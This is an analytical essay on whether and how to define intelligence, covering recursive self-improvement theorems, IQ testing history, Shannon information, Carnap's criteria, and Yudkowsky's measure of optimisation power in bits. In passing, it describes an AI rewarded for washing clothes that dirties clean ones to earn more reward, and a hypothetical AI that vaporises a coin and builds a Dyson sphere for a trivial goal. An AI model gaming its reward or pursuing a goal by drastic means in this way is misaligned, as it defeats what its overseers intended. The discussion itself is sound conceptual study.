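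A better reason to connect complexity with intelligence is Shane Legg's proof that a program able to learn to predict *every* sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. Mahoney cites Legg's paper in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*. But a system can design a better computer chip without being able to predict every such sequence. Most complex sequences look like coin tosses, and nobody needs to predict them. Also, the fact that a task requires complexity does not mean that more complexity would bring more ability. Mahoney saw part of the difficulty and asked in the same message whether a simpler program could make up for its lack of knowledge with brute-force computation.

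Yudkowsky says Mahoney's definition *requires* complexity to increase. In Yampolskiy's summary, improvement means doing better at a goal, and the limit on complexity is a theorem about programs that improve in this sense. If Yampolskiy is right, the theorem is even weaker as an objection, because it allows a program to keep improving forever while its complexity barely changes. Mahoney reported writing a self-improving program himself, though a "rather trivial" one.

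Another assumption is that the system is isolated. Mahoney explained that self-improvement should use no outside information, in a message that *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes in full. This requirement excludes machine learning, human education and evolution, which are the main ways anything has become more intelligent so far. Mahoney also conceded that the paper's definitions didn't distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program that gets better results when it runs for longer, and asked how self-improvement could be defined "in a meaningful way".

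Some recent papers that make this argument treat isolation more carefully. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) considers a language model that repeatedly trains on its own output, and proves that this can't add information about whatever the model is trying to learn. For example, a model learns nothing new about tomorrow's weather by training on its own guesses about it. But the paper notes that the proof's assumption fails if the model has outside data or a reliable check on its answers. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, add that a system can be autonomous without being isolated. It could run experiments, read instruments and submit its proofs to a proof checker without human help. They also accept that a finite system can make better use of information it already has, as the chess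 program does with its tables.

Yudkowsky reports that Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, used a stricter definition, by which a Turing machine improves itself only if it becomes a hypercomputer, a machine that can solve problems no Turing machine can. Chalmers replies that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, so a machine could become far more intelligent than we are without leaving it.

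Critics found the flaws in Mahoney's and Bringsjord's definitions by comparing them with a rough idea of what a self-improving machine would do, such as rewriting its code or earning money to buy more computing time. If everyone had accepted the formal definition and dropped the rough idea, critics would have had no way to tell that the theorem was about something else. Defenders of early definition could still say, with a lot of truth, that the fault lies in choosing bad definitions rather than in choosing them early, and that the flaws were so easy to find because Mahoney and Bringsjord had been exact.

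### The history of intelligence testing

Psychologists have measured human intelligence for more than a century without agreeing on what it is. Francis Galton, who made the first attempt, started from the theory that intelligence depended on how sharp a person's senses were, so he measured the senses (Minton, 1998).

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon started from the practical problem of how French schools could identify the children who required special teaching. Doctors were deciding this largely on the word of the parents. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, warned that parents who wanted free board and lodging for a child might teach the child to fake a disability. His alternative was a series of short tests of increasing difficulty. One of the easiest was to follow a lighted match with the eyes, and another was to tell a piece of chocolate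 from a block of wood.

Binet called "intelligence" a vague word and said that his intelligence scale was "not a theoretical work". He kept the tests that worked in hospitals and schools and discarded the rest. People who designed tests from theory alone reminded him of someone exploring Algeria on a map in a dressing gown. He thought good judgement was the most important part of intelligence, but he departed from this view when necessary, since nobody can test the judgement of a one-year-old. He also said that the scale ranked children without strictly measuring them, and that it did not predict their future.

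Later testers were less cautious. During the First World War, the US Army tested recruits on a large scale. According to History Matters, this gave psychology new credibility and started a public argument about what the tests meant for democracy. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned that because the results were numbers, people would mistake the test for something like a foot rule. In *The Future For The Tests*, he accused the psychologist Lewis Terman and others of claiming to measure hereditary ability when their observations began at age four. But he accepted in *The Abuse Of The Tests* that the tests might help considerably in sorting children into school classes.

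In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, proposed that "intelligence is what the tests test". He meant this as a narrow starting point, to be extended as psychologists learned more, though people often quote it as a joke or a blunder. He wished psychologists had picked a more technical word, because the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader, but wrote that "the damage is done". His example was the army's finding that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, which had alarmed the public. The finding meant only that scores on these tests stop rising at around that age, which Boring compared to height levelling off at around twenty.

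The definition let psychologists compare scores on different tests. They found that people who did well on one test tended to do well on others, which suggested a common factor. But exact numbers could still be misinterpreted. Boring wrote that if an ability has a 60% correlation with test scores, we can think of it as roughly 60% intelligence and 40% something else. Statisticians would normally square the correlation, which gives 36% and 64%.

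The drawbacks of intelligence tests lasted longer. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, think that the tests arrived somewhat too early, before scientists had paid much attention to the concept of intelligence, and that the tests' limitations constrained much of the later research. Many people also came to treat an IQ score as a complete and permanent measure of someone's mind.

The history gives some support to the informal approach, because Binet made a useful instrument with a loose concept, and most of the trouble began when people took "intelligence" to mean the test score. But it gives little reason to hope that a good definition will follow in time. Urbina and Dillon compare the definitions of intelligence that fourteen experts gave in 1921 with those that twenty-four gave in 1986. The later definitions were more sophisticated, but the experts may have disagreed more.

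### Refuting a claim that has no exact terms

If "intelligence" has no fixed meaning, a claim about an intelligence explosion seems hard to prove wrong, because its defenders could dismiss any counterexample as involving the wrong kind of intelligence.

Yudkowsky answers that finding good definitions is part of the problem, and that anyone may dispute the ones he suggests. He would judge a definition by whether it helps to predict what happens when a system tries to make itself smarter. He does want the subject to become more formal, and proposes that people on each side write down a curve showing how much further improvement they think an improvement would bring, and say which curves the historical record rules out.

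Critics have already objected to the singularity hypothesis without these curves or a formula for intelligence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that it depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't adequately supported.

An exchange between Chalmers and the AI researcher Drew McDermott shows where an informal argument runs into difficulty. McDermott objected that a series of improvements may never get past a certain limit. If the first adds 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds 1. Chalmers replied that his argument had already excluded this by stipulating that every step adds at least some fixed amount, δ. After enough such steps, a system will pass any given level.

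But whether the steps have a minimum size depends on the scale. Suppose successive machines score 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on without limit on some test. If we replace each score $s$ with $1 - 1/s$, the scores become 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The machines and their order are the same, but now the steps shrink towards zero and no machine reaches 1. So Chalmers and McDermott can't settle their disagreement by ranking the machines. They would need a reason to prefer one scale, and the rough concept of intelligence doesn't provide one.

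## The case for precise definitions early

An exact definition can supply a reason to prefer one scale to another. Telegraph engineers needed such a reason in the 1920s to compare how much different systems could send. There are 26<sup>10</sup> possible strings of ten letters and 26<sup>20</sup> of twenty, so if we measure a message by the number of possibilities, doubling its length squares the amount. In 1928 Ralph Hartley of Bell Labs proposed using the logarithm of that number. On his scale, a message twice as long holds twice as much information, which matches the time it takes to send.

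### Shannon's measure of information

Hartley's measure ignores the fact that some messages are more likely than others. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, took this into account in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). If a source produces symbols with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the average information per symbol is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i \text{ bits.}$$

Suppose a weather station reports sun half the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and snow an eighth of the time each. Hartley's measure gives 2 bits per report because there are four possibilities, while Shannon's gives 1.75. A telegraphist who sends 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow uses 1.75 digits per report on average. Shannon proved that no code the receiver can reliably decode uses fewer on average.

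He also showed that this is the only formula, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three requirements. A small change in the probabilities should change the amount of information only slightly. More equally likely options should mean more information. Splitting a choice into stages should leave the total unchanged. In the weather example, the receiver first learns whether it is sunny (1 bit), then half the time whether it is cloudy (1 bit), and a quarter of the time whether it is rain or snow (1 bit). The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 bits, as before.

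Shannon wrote that the real justification of his definitions would "reside in their implications", not in these requirements. Most surprisingly, he proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, and that below this rate a sender can make errors as rare as they like without slowing down further. Engineers had generally assumed that the only way to make errors rarer was to keep slowing down. A line that flips 11% of binary digits at random has a capacity of about half a bit per digit, so a good enough code can carry 49 digits of message in every 100 digits sent, almost without error.

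It is debatable whether Shannon's definition of information came early, since telegraphs had existed for a century and engineers knew what they wanted from them. Shannon could also ignore meaning, because a telegraph company only has to deliver the right letters. A page of random letters contains more information by his measure than a page of a good novel. People who study intelligence have no comparable set of engineering problems, and it is less obvious what they can leave out.

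Shannon's definition of channel capacity came long before the technology it guided. Practical codes that came close to capacity appeared only in the 1990s, but for more than forty years before that, engineers could calculate how far their codes fell short. Some researchers have since tried to define optimisation as precisely as Shannon defined information.

### Carnap's four criteria

Shannon gave up part of the ordinary meaning of "information" and got theorems in return. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of trade "explication" in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Chen (2026) explains in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that Carnap thought an explication can't be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. Carnap judged explications by four criteria.

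The new concept should be *similar* enough to the old one to replace it in most cases. For example, zoologists stopped calling whales fish but still call salmon fish. It should be *exact*, so that it connects with other scientific concepts. It should be *fruitful*, which for Carnap meant that scientists can use it to state many general laws, as they can with temperature. And it should be as *simple* as the other three requirements allow. Carnap thought numerical concepts were usually the most fruitful. But he also mentioned quantities that psychologists had defined exactly through tests and later dropped because no laws connected them with anything else.

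Pei Wang, one of the researchers who gave Kruel dates without objecting, applied the criteria to intelligence. Wang (2019) argues in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that a working definition sets the aim of a research project, and that researchers follow one even if they never state it. Researchers who think intelligence lies in the structure of the brain will model neurons, while those who think it is the ability to solve hard problems will look for the best program for each problem. A team that tries to do both will make conflicting design decisions.

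Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system must have limited computing power, work under time pressure and accept tasks its designers didn't foresee. By this definition, an ordinary sorting program has no intelligence, however useful it is. A system that learns sensibly from experience is intelligent even if the world then changes and its performance gets worse. The definition has shaped Wang's program, NARS, which combines small steps of inference as time allows instead of using a separate algorithm for each kind of problem.

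Wang also thinks that the choice of definition affects whether "superintelligence" makes sense. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines will overtake people as they become able to solve more problems. If it is a set of principles that people already follow, Wang sees no room for superintelligence. However, Wang accepts that a machine following these principles may be better than people at solving certain problems, so the second definition doesn't rule out the capabilities that worry people.

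The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published several commentaries on Wang's article. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, objected that the definition takes two and a half pages to explain, so it fails Wang's own test of exactness. Stone also warned that definitions can exclude good research, and preferred that the field have many definitions. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, complained that Wang had offered only a theory of what intelligence is, which recalls Yudkowsky's worry about defining fire as phlogiston. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggested giving success at tasks a slightly larger role.

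Wang can accept much of this. Even if the field keeps many definitions, as Stone wants, Wang can still ask each team to say which one it is using. That request may be the most useful part of Wang's proposal.

### The criteria applied to one definition

Chen uses the criteria to compare six definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to the environment, learning efficiently and predicting.

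Defining intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems is fairly close to ordinary usage, and AI developers already compare systems by giving them hard problems. But the definition gives no way to compare a system that is superb at one problem with a system that is decent at many. It also implies that a person becomes more intelligent by sitting inside a very strong, fast robot, since they can then solve more problems, even though they are no cleverer than before. The same problem arises with the person who received ten billion dollars in Muehlhauser's example.

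The definition's main weakness is its lack of exactness. It needs the word "complex" to exclude simple problems, because some slime moulds can find the shortest path through a maze. But there is no agreed measure of complexity, and a problem that is complex for a person may be simple for a machine.

The definition has been moderately *fruitful*. Chen cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.43 between complex problem-solving and IQ scores, which means that each accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other. Chen adds that examiners won't be able to mark very capable systems on problems whose answers the examiners don't know. This is true of some problems, such as how to run a country, but a mathematical proof can be far easier to check than to find.

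The definition is very *simple*, but Carnap considered simplicity the least important of the four.

We could make the definition more exact by measuring a problem's complexity by how long a typical adult takes to solve it. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes several minutes and recognising a friend takes less than a second, so a pocket calculator would count as more intelligent than a system that recognises faces. The definition would be more exact but less similar to the ordinary concept of intelligence, and we have no rule for deciding whether that trade is worthwhile.

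Chen defines intelligence as prediction, extended to include the ability to benefit from what one predicts. Wang used the same four criteria but chose adaptation, one of the definitions Chen finds less satisfactory. Wang had expected such disagreement because researchers weight the criteria differently. The criteria still help Wang and Chen identify the trade-offs in each definition.

### Measures under pressure

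In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The usual, simpler version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Chen describes an AI rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes. In an ordinary household, the number of dirty garments it washes is a fair guide to how well it does its job, but the AI could earn more reward by dirtying clean clothes and washing them again.

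John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, thinks this is a reason to look for exact definitions of things like goals and optimisation. His *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) defines the "true name" of a concept as a mathematical formulation that still captures the concept when something optimises hard against it. One of his examples is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

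Suppose a secret number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and a spy sees only its square. A guard who checks the correlation between the secret and what the spy sees will find that it is zero. Yet a spy who sees 0 knows the secret, and one who sees 1 can rule out 0. The mutual information is about 0.92 bits, so a guard who checked that instead would notice the leak. If the mutual information were zero, the spy could learn nothing about the secret from any analysis of the signal, because a theorem called the data-processing inequality shows that analysing a signal can't increase the information it carries about the secret.

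A reader objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that "Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation". Suppose that $u$ is what we really want, and that our proxy $\hat{u}$ is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $x^*$ be the outcome that is really best and $\hat{x}$ the one that is best according to the proxy. Then

$$u(\hat{x}) \ge \hat{u}(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \ge \hat{u}(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge u(x^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

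If the proxy is accurate to within one point everywhere, maximising it gives a result at most two points worse than the best possible. The laundry machine's proxy is about right in ordinary households but badly wrong in the household the machine would create, so this limit doesn't apply.

This is a questionable argument for exactness because "number of dirty garments washed" is already exact. An early formal definition might only be a more convincing proxy. It is also hard to know when someone has found a true name. A physicist can test a theory's predictions and a mathematician can check a proof, but Altair (2025) says in *Agent foundations* that this kind of research is not really science or mathematics.

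A defender of exact definitions can reply that anyone who trains a machine must give it some signal to learn from, so they will use a proxy whether or not they have thought about it. The data-processing inequality suggests what evidence for a true name would look like, because it covers every method of analysis, including those not yet invented. None of the definitions of intelligence discussed so far comes with such a theorem. Mahoney's theorem does cover every isolated program that improves itself, but it is about the wrong quantity.

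### Arguments about a word

Before Carnap, scholars who disagreed about probability had mostly attacked one another's definitions. Carnap asked what each of them was trying to define, and found that some meant how strongly the evidence supports a claim, while others meant how often something happens in the long run. If one person says that an untested coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and another says that nobody can know the chance without tossing it thousands of times, both may be right.

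Arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI) can go wrong in a similar way. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said AGI was not far off, defining it as a machine that outperforms a typical person at virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus seriously doubted the forecast and accused Legg of moving the goalposts, since the two had discussed the term differently a year before. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher David Danks and three colleagues think AGI already exists by reasonable standards.

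Because Legg said what he meant by "AGI", we can separate his two disagreements with Marcus. Evidence can settle whether machines will soon pass Legg's test, but not whether passing it deserves the name "AGI".

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has argued that people can recognise progress without a definition. John Vastola's essay *What is intelligence?* (2025) reports Sohl-Dickstein's example of the Wright brothers, who went from short hops in 1903 to flights of tens of miles in 1905 without defining flight. Anyone could see that their machines were getting better, even if critics could complain that they didn't fly like birds.

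In a passage headed "Against non-definition", Vastola accepts most of this but thinks attempting a definition still helps people work out what they are looking for. Vastola defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals under constraints such as limited time, energy and memory. This definition only has to be useful, so it supports Yudkowsky's approach more than Shannon's.

The Wrights' history provides a better reply. In 1901 their glider produced much less lift than the published figures predicted. They built a wind tunnel, measured lift on small model wings, and concluded that one accepted number in the lift equation was about 50% too high. Like the builder in Yudkowsky's aircraft example, they needed to measure lift.

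### Momentum and fitness

These arguments all assume that concepts like intelligence can be defined exactly. The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned this in a 2018 essay, *Realism about rationality*, which contrasts momentum, which has an exact definition, with evolutionary fitness, which is much harder to formalise.

Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness than momentum, and that some people working on AI safety were treating it like momentum. Momentum is mass multiplied by velocity. If a 1-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second hits a 2-kilogram ball at rest and sticks to it, we can calculate that the two move off together at 1 metre per second without knowing what they are made of. Fitness, roughly an organism's ability to survive and reproduce, depends on many details of the organism and its surroundings. Thick fur, for example, helps an animal in the Arctic but could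 kill it in the Sahara. Biologists need the concept, but they have no short formula for calculating an animal's fitness from a description of it. Wang mentions a related criticism, that researchers who look for a few principles behind intelligence suffer from "physics envy".

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied that his work didn't depend on the answer. He thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but pointed out that biologists study fitness anyway and don't seem to worry much about how real it is.

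Fitness also has some exact mathematics. Suppose half the bacteria in a dish carry a gene that gives them 10% more offspring than the rest. In the next generation their share will be 1.1/(1.1 + 1), or about 52.4%. The same equation works for any organism that reproduces by copying itself. But biologists usually have to count offspring to find the 10%, because they can't calculate it from the gene. With a similar theory of intelligence, we might be able to work out what follows once a machine has a certain level of ability, but we couldn't predict what level the next design will reach, which is what someone predicting an intelligence explosion wants to know.

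Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, sided with Ngo and focused on precision. An imprecise theory can be useful on its own, but if we build a second theory on top of it and a machine on top of that, the errors accumulate. Shah doubted that theories of rationality would be precise enough to build on in this way.

### Two exact definitions

If precise definitions led to agreement, two people who each wrote down a formula for intelligence should at least agree on easy cases. Two recent papers provide a small test of this.

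Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate more. Let $S$ be the given examples, $\hat{S}$ the generated ones and $F$ a set of judges. Each judge $f$ gives every item a score from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ combines a judge's scores into one number, such as their average. A system is intelligent about the concept, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

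$$\sup_{f \in F}\left|\,\sigma(\{f(x) : x \in S\}) - \sigma(\{f(x') : x' \in \hat{S}\})\,\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the largest gap that any judge finds. In Ng's example, ChatGPT imitates the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. If the judge that finds the largest gap gives real Ghibli images an average score of 0.90 and ChatGPT's images an average of 0.84, the gap is 0.06, so ChatGPT passes at a tolerance of 0.1.

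Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, uses a ratio instead:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\log_2 N}{C},$$

where $C$ is the length of the system's full description in bits, and $N$ is the number of independent outputs it can produce, meaning outputs that don't help anyone predict one another. A system "knows" a subject if $N$ can grow without limit while $C$ stays fixed. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries and takes up about 700 bits, so its ratio is about 0.01. If we add about 100 bits of rules for carrying digits, the system can multiply numbers of any length. For two 100-digit numbers its ratio is about 0.8, and it keeps rising as the numbers get longer.

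The two definitions classify the multiplication table differently. Ng explicitly allows systems that rely on memory, so a table of correct answers is intelligent about the products it contains, whereas under Choi's definition it has only memorised them. Choi calculates that a table of replies to every possible 100-word conversation would have a ratio of about 10<sup>−400</sup>, however convincing its replies were. Even a circuit that correctly adds any two 64-bit numbers doesn't know addition in Choi's sense, because adding longer numbers would take a bigger circuit. Ng's definition also covers a species that reproduces generation after generation, and a company that keeps launching products in the same style.

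They disagree in the other direction about a program that multiplies numbers of any length but always carries the wrong digit. It can give unlimited answers, nearly all of them wrong. Choi says it is badly calibrated but not unintelligent, because the ratio doesn't depend on correctness. By Ng's definition it has little intelligence about multiplication, since any judge who can multiply will notice the errors. Choi admits that a source of truly random numbers also technically meets his criterion, but it would fail Ng's test for almost any concept except randomness.

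Choi expects the objection that he has merely redefined the word "intelligence". He answers that if intelligence is a natural kind, his ratio measures it, and if it isn't, the ratio still measures something real. The second half is reasonable, but the first doesn't follow, because some other formula might measure the natural kind, and Ng could make the same claim. More likely, the two are defining different things, as Carnap found with probability. Ng is interested in how faithfully a system can reproduce a pattern, and Choi in how much it can do with a short description.

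A program that repeats its input scores highly on both definitions. Given Ghibli images, it returns the same images, so no judge in Ng's formula can find a gap. It also meets Choi's criterion, because it can produce unlimited independent outputs from a very short description. Choi could object that it can only copy, but for inputs of the same length its ratio would be higher than that of the program that multiplies correctly.

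## Optimisation power measured in bits

Ng's and Choi's formulas both ignore what a system is trying to achieve, which is partly why a program that only copies can score so well on both. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power starts from the system's preference ordering. He described it in September 2008 in *Optimization*, and again on 27 October in *Measuring Optimization Power*. His description is exact enough to calculate with, though Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) calls it informal.

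### From a ranking to a number

To use the measure, we rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and find the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the outcome the system actually achieved. We then take minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. If $x$ is the outcome and $P$ the baseline distribution, the optimisation power is

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x).$$

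Suppose there are eight outcomes, all equally likely under the baseline, and a system achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits. The worst scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good as it. If only one random attempt in a million would match or beat a result, that result scores 19.9 bits.

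The formula counts every outcome at least as good as the one achieved, because almost any particular outcome is rare if we describe it in enough detail. A shuffled pack of cards, for example, is in one of about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> orders. But someone who only wants a red card on top, and gets one, scores 1 bit, because half of the possible orders have a red card on top.

Many actions have uncertain results. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) defines the optimisation power of an action $a$ as the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is if the system takes that action:

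$$\mathrm{OP}(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\,\mathrm{OP}(x).$$

If a robot leaves an eight-position puzzle in the best position (3 bits) 60% of the time and in the second best (2 bits) 40% of the time, its optimisation power is the long-run average, 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2, or 2.6 bits. A few attempts can give a misleading estimate of that average. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a robot that reached the second-best position twice and the best once. That is about 2.3 bits per attempt, but the robot may have been unlucky, and its long-run average could be close to 3.

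The zero point of this scale is also a little misleading. A robot that leaves the puzzle in a random position averages about 1.1 bits, because it is sometimes lucky and no outcome scores below 0 to cancel the luck out. Its scores on a hundred puzzles add up to about 109 bits, even though it does nothing useful.

### The drive to the airport

Yudkowsky explained the intuition behind the measure in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagined visiting a distant city, where a friend drives him to the airport. He doesn't know the streets, so he can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction. But he can predict that they will reach the airport, and he would predict the same if the friend lived across town and had to take a different route. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight and is a competent driver who knows the city.

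This is unlike most scientific prediction. An astronomer who wants to know where the planets will be next year usually has to calculate where they will be in between. Chess is more like the drive, because Yudkowsky can predict the outcome without predicting the moves. He would predict the same next move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, since in both cases he would guess the move that looked best to him. He believes Kasparov is the stronger player in the sense that he gives a higher probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

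Readers pointed out that a predictable end and unpredictable steps aren't enough to show that something is steering. A pinball takes an unpredictable path between the bumpers and still ends up in the hole at the bottom. A reader of the 2012 rerun of *Belief in Intelligence* added that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, though about half the tosses in a long series will be heads.

The measure in bits handles both cases well. A thousand fair tosses give between 450 and 550 heads more than 99% of the time, so that result scores less than 0.02 bits. The pinball would also have reached the hole without anyone steering it. But random turns would rarely take a car to the airport. If there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one sequence of turns gets there in time, a driver turning at random would succeed once in 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, attempts, so the friend's drive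 scores 15.8 bits.

### Exhaustive search

Measuring optimisation power in bits ignores the resources used, an objection that Tim Tyler, a reader of Yudkowsky's posts, raised in 2008. If a lock has a million possible codes, a locksmith who works out the code from the sound of the mechanism scores 19.9 bits, and so does a machine that tries every code in turn.

The same objection came up in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. A defender of the measure replied that it scores the outcome, and an exhaustive search achieves nothing if it runs out of time. If somebody will smash an AI in a year unless it produces results, and its search would take longer, the AI will score zero.

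At one code per second, the machine needs about twelve days to try every code on the lock, and with that much time it scores 19.9 bits. If a guard comes by after an hour, it has time for only 3,600 codes, so its chance of success is 0.36% and its expected score is about 0.07 bits. A locksmith who can open the lock in ten minutes still scores 19.9 bits.

The critic conceded that the objection was largely ineffective, but added that someone still has to specify the limits, since ten minutes and ten years of exhaustive search get different scores. The defender accepted this too. The score applies to a whole system, including its hardware, power supply and available time, and not to an algorithm on its own.

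### Rarity and difficulty

Shane Legg's objection in the comments on *Optimization* is harder to answer. He pointed out that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope leading to the best point. A larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if there is no such slope or the slopes lead the wrong way.

Phil Goetz, another reader, gave the example of looking for the point closest to zero. If a point has 100 coordinates and each can take a thousand values, the best point is one in 1000<sup>100</sup>, which is nearly 1,000 bits. A program can find it by setting every coordinate to zero. Adding coordinates can make the score as large as we like but hardly makes the problem more difficult.

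Solutions to two problems can also score the same number of bits when one problem is much harder than the other. A reader of Armstrong's post compared subtraction with a logic problem in which each variable in a long formula must be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Suppose each problem has only one right answer, which is 100 binary digits long. A random guess would have a 1 in 2<sup>100</sup> chance of being right in either case, so both solutions score 100 bits. But a pocket calculator can subtract, and nobody knows a method that solves every logic problem of this kind quickly.

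Yudkowsky answered that people shouldn't confuse the difficulty of a problem, the optimisation power exerted in solving it, and intelligence. Difficulty depends on who is solving the problem. Deep Blue's programmers worked hard once, and after that they could win a game of chess by pressing a button. Deep Blue still had to steer every game towards a win, and he thought we should compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, not with its programmers.

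Yudkowsky made a similar reply to a reader called Toby, who had compared two tasks that each involve producing ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits have to be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits have to form an MP3 file of a nice song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, though the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for somebody who could only test random strings, and that it looks easy to us because we solve it in our heads as soon as we read it.

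This is a fair defence of the measure as a measure of results. But Yudkowsky had introduced it to quantify "the power of a mind or mindlike process", and Legg replied that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get an enormous score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. Legg seems to be right about this. Dividing the score by the resources used doesn't solve the problem, because the subtraction program also uses very little computing time.

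Legg thought that only a strong believer in the "no free lunch" theorems could disagree. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search method beats blind guessing when we average over every possible way of assigning values to the options, so an algorithm that does better than others on one class of problems must do worse on another. Under that average, any method that never repeats a guess would need about half a million tries to find one target among a million options, and rarity would be a good guide to difficulty. But real problems are not a random sample of all possible problems, and a good search method uses their structure.

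Yudkowsky suggested making rarity a better measure of difficulty by giving more baseline probability to the options a searcher would try first. The point closest to zero would then score very little, because almost anyone would try it early. He warned, however, that choosing the baseline this way means "bringing your own intelligence into the problem".

### Small improvements and modest goals

Armstrong's own objection was that the score measures how hard it would be to find a solution by chance, not how good the solution is. If an AI's solution scores ten thousand bits more than the human one but is only slightly better, he wrote, the AI "is not one to fear".

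One reader thought this was a strength of the measure, because it shows that the problem leaves little room for improvement. Another gave the example of a problem whose solutions are worth between 0 and 1, with half of them worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The problem, rather than the AI, limits the gain. Even so, we can't tell from the number of bits how much the AI would change anything, which is what matters for Armstrong's purpose. Measures that use utilities as well as rankings are meant to capture this.

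A low score can be misleading too. Yudkowsky imagined a switch that will either save or destroy the world, and nobody knows which way it is set. Someone who sets it correctly scores 1 bit, the same as someone who turns a coin heads up. A commenter described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin does not land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere to power an endless search of the universe in case the coin survived. It scores at most 1 bit, because the coin already had an even chance of landing tails.

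Yudkowsky claimed in *Optimization* that an AI with only a weak ability to steer towards what it prefers could not do much harm. The AI in this example has a strong ability and a modest goal, so his claim may still be true. But the number of bits doesn't distinguish a weak system from a powerful one with an easy goal. The score is for one system pursuing one goal. To measure a more general ability, we would need to test the system on many tasks and decide how to weight them.

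### Who chooses the baseline?

Yudkowsky described the baseline both as a random choice from all possible outcomes and as the probability of the outcome without optimisation. The 2012 rerun of *Measuring Optimization Power* summarises the idea in the second way. The two baselines can give very different results. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics hold in one and break down in a different way in each of the others. If we count all the outcomes equally, anything that "prefers" the laws of physics to hold gets an enormous score, even though they would have held anyway.

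Counting outcomes equally also makes the score depend on where we stop counting. Tyler gave the example of compressing the human genome by finding the shortest program that prints it. The task is probably equally hard whether we search all programs of up to one gigabyte or up to ten. But a gigabyte is eight billion bits, so the larger space is about 2<sup>72,000,000,000</sup> times as big, and the same program, found in the same way, scores 72 billion bits more. We could avoid this by giving longer programs less weight, but then the score would depend on the programming language.

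If we ask instead what would have happened without the optimiser, we have to decide what takes its place. The friend's drive to the airport could have any of these scores:

| Baseline | Chance of arriving in time | Score of the friend's drive |
|---|---|---|
| A driver who turns at random | 1 in 59,049 | 15.8 bits |
| A visitor with a bad map | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| A typical local driver | 95% | 0.07 bits |
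| The passenger's real expectation of the friend | 99% | 0.01 bits |

All four baselines could be reasonable for some purpose. The first measures how much the friend's choices at the junctions mattered, and the third measures how much better the friend is than other drivers.

Yudkowsky noticed that people often use a human baseline without realising it. They give no credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, however hard a snail would find them. Suppose a random program would match a typical person at some task once in 2<sup>40</sup> tries, which puts the person at 40 bits, and an AI system improves from 10 bits to 35 on the same scale. The system has gained 25 bits, but nearly everyone still does better, so it scores almost nothing against a human baseline both before and after. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason people said in 2008 that AI had made no progress.

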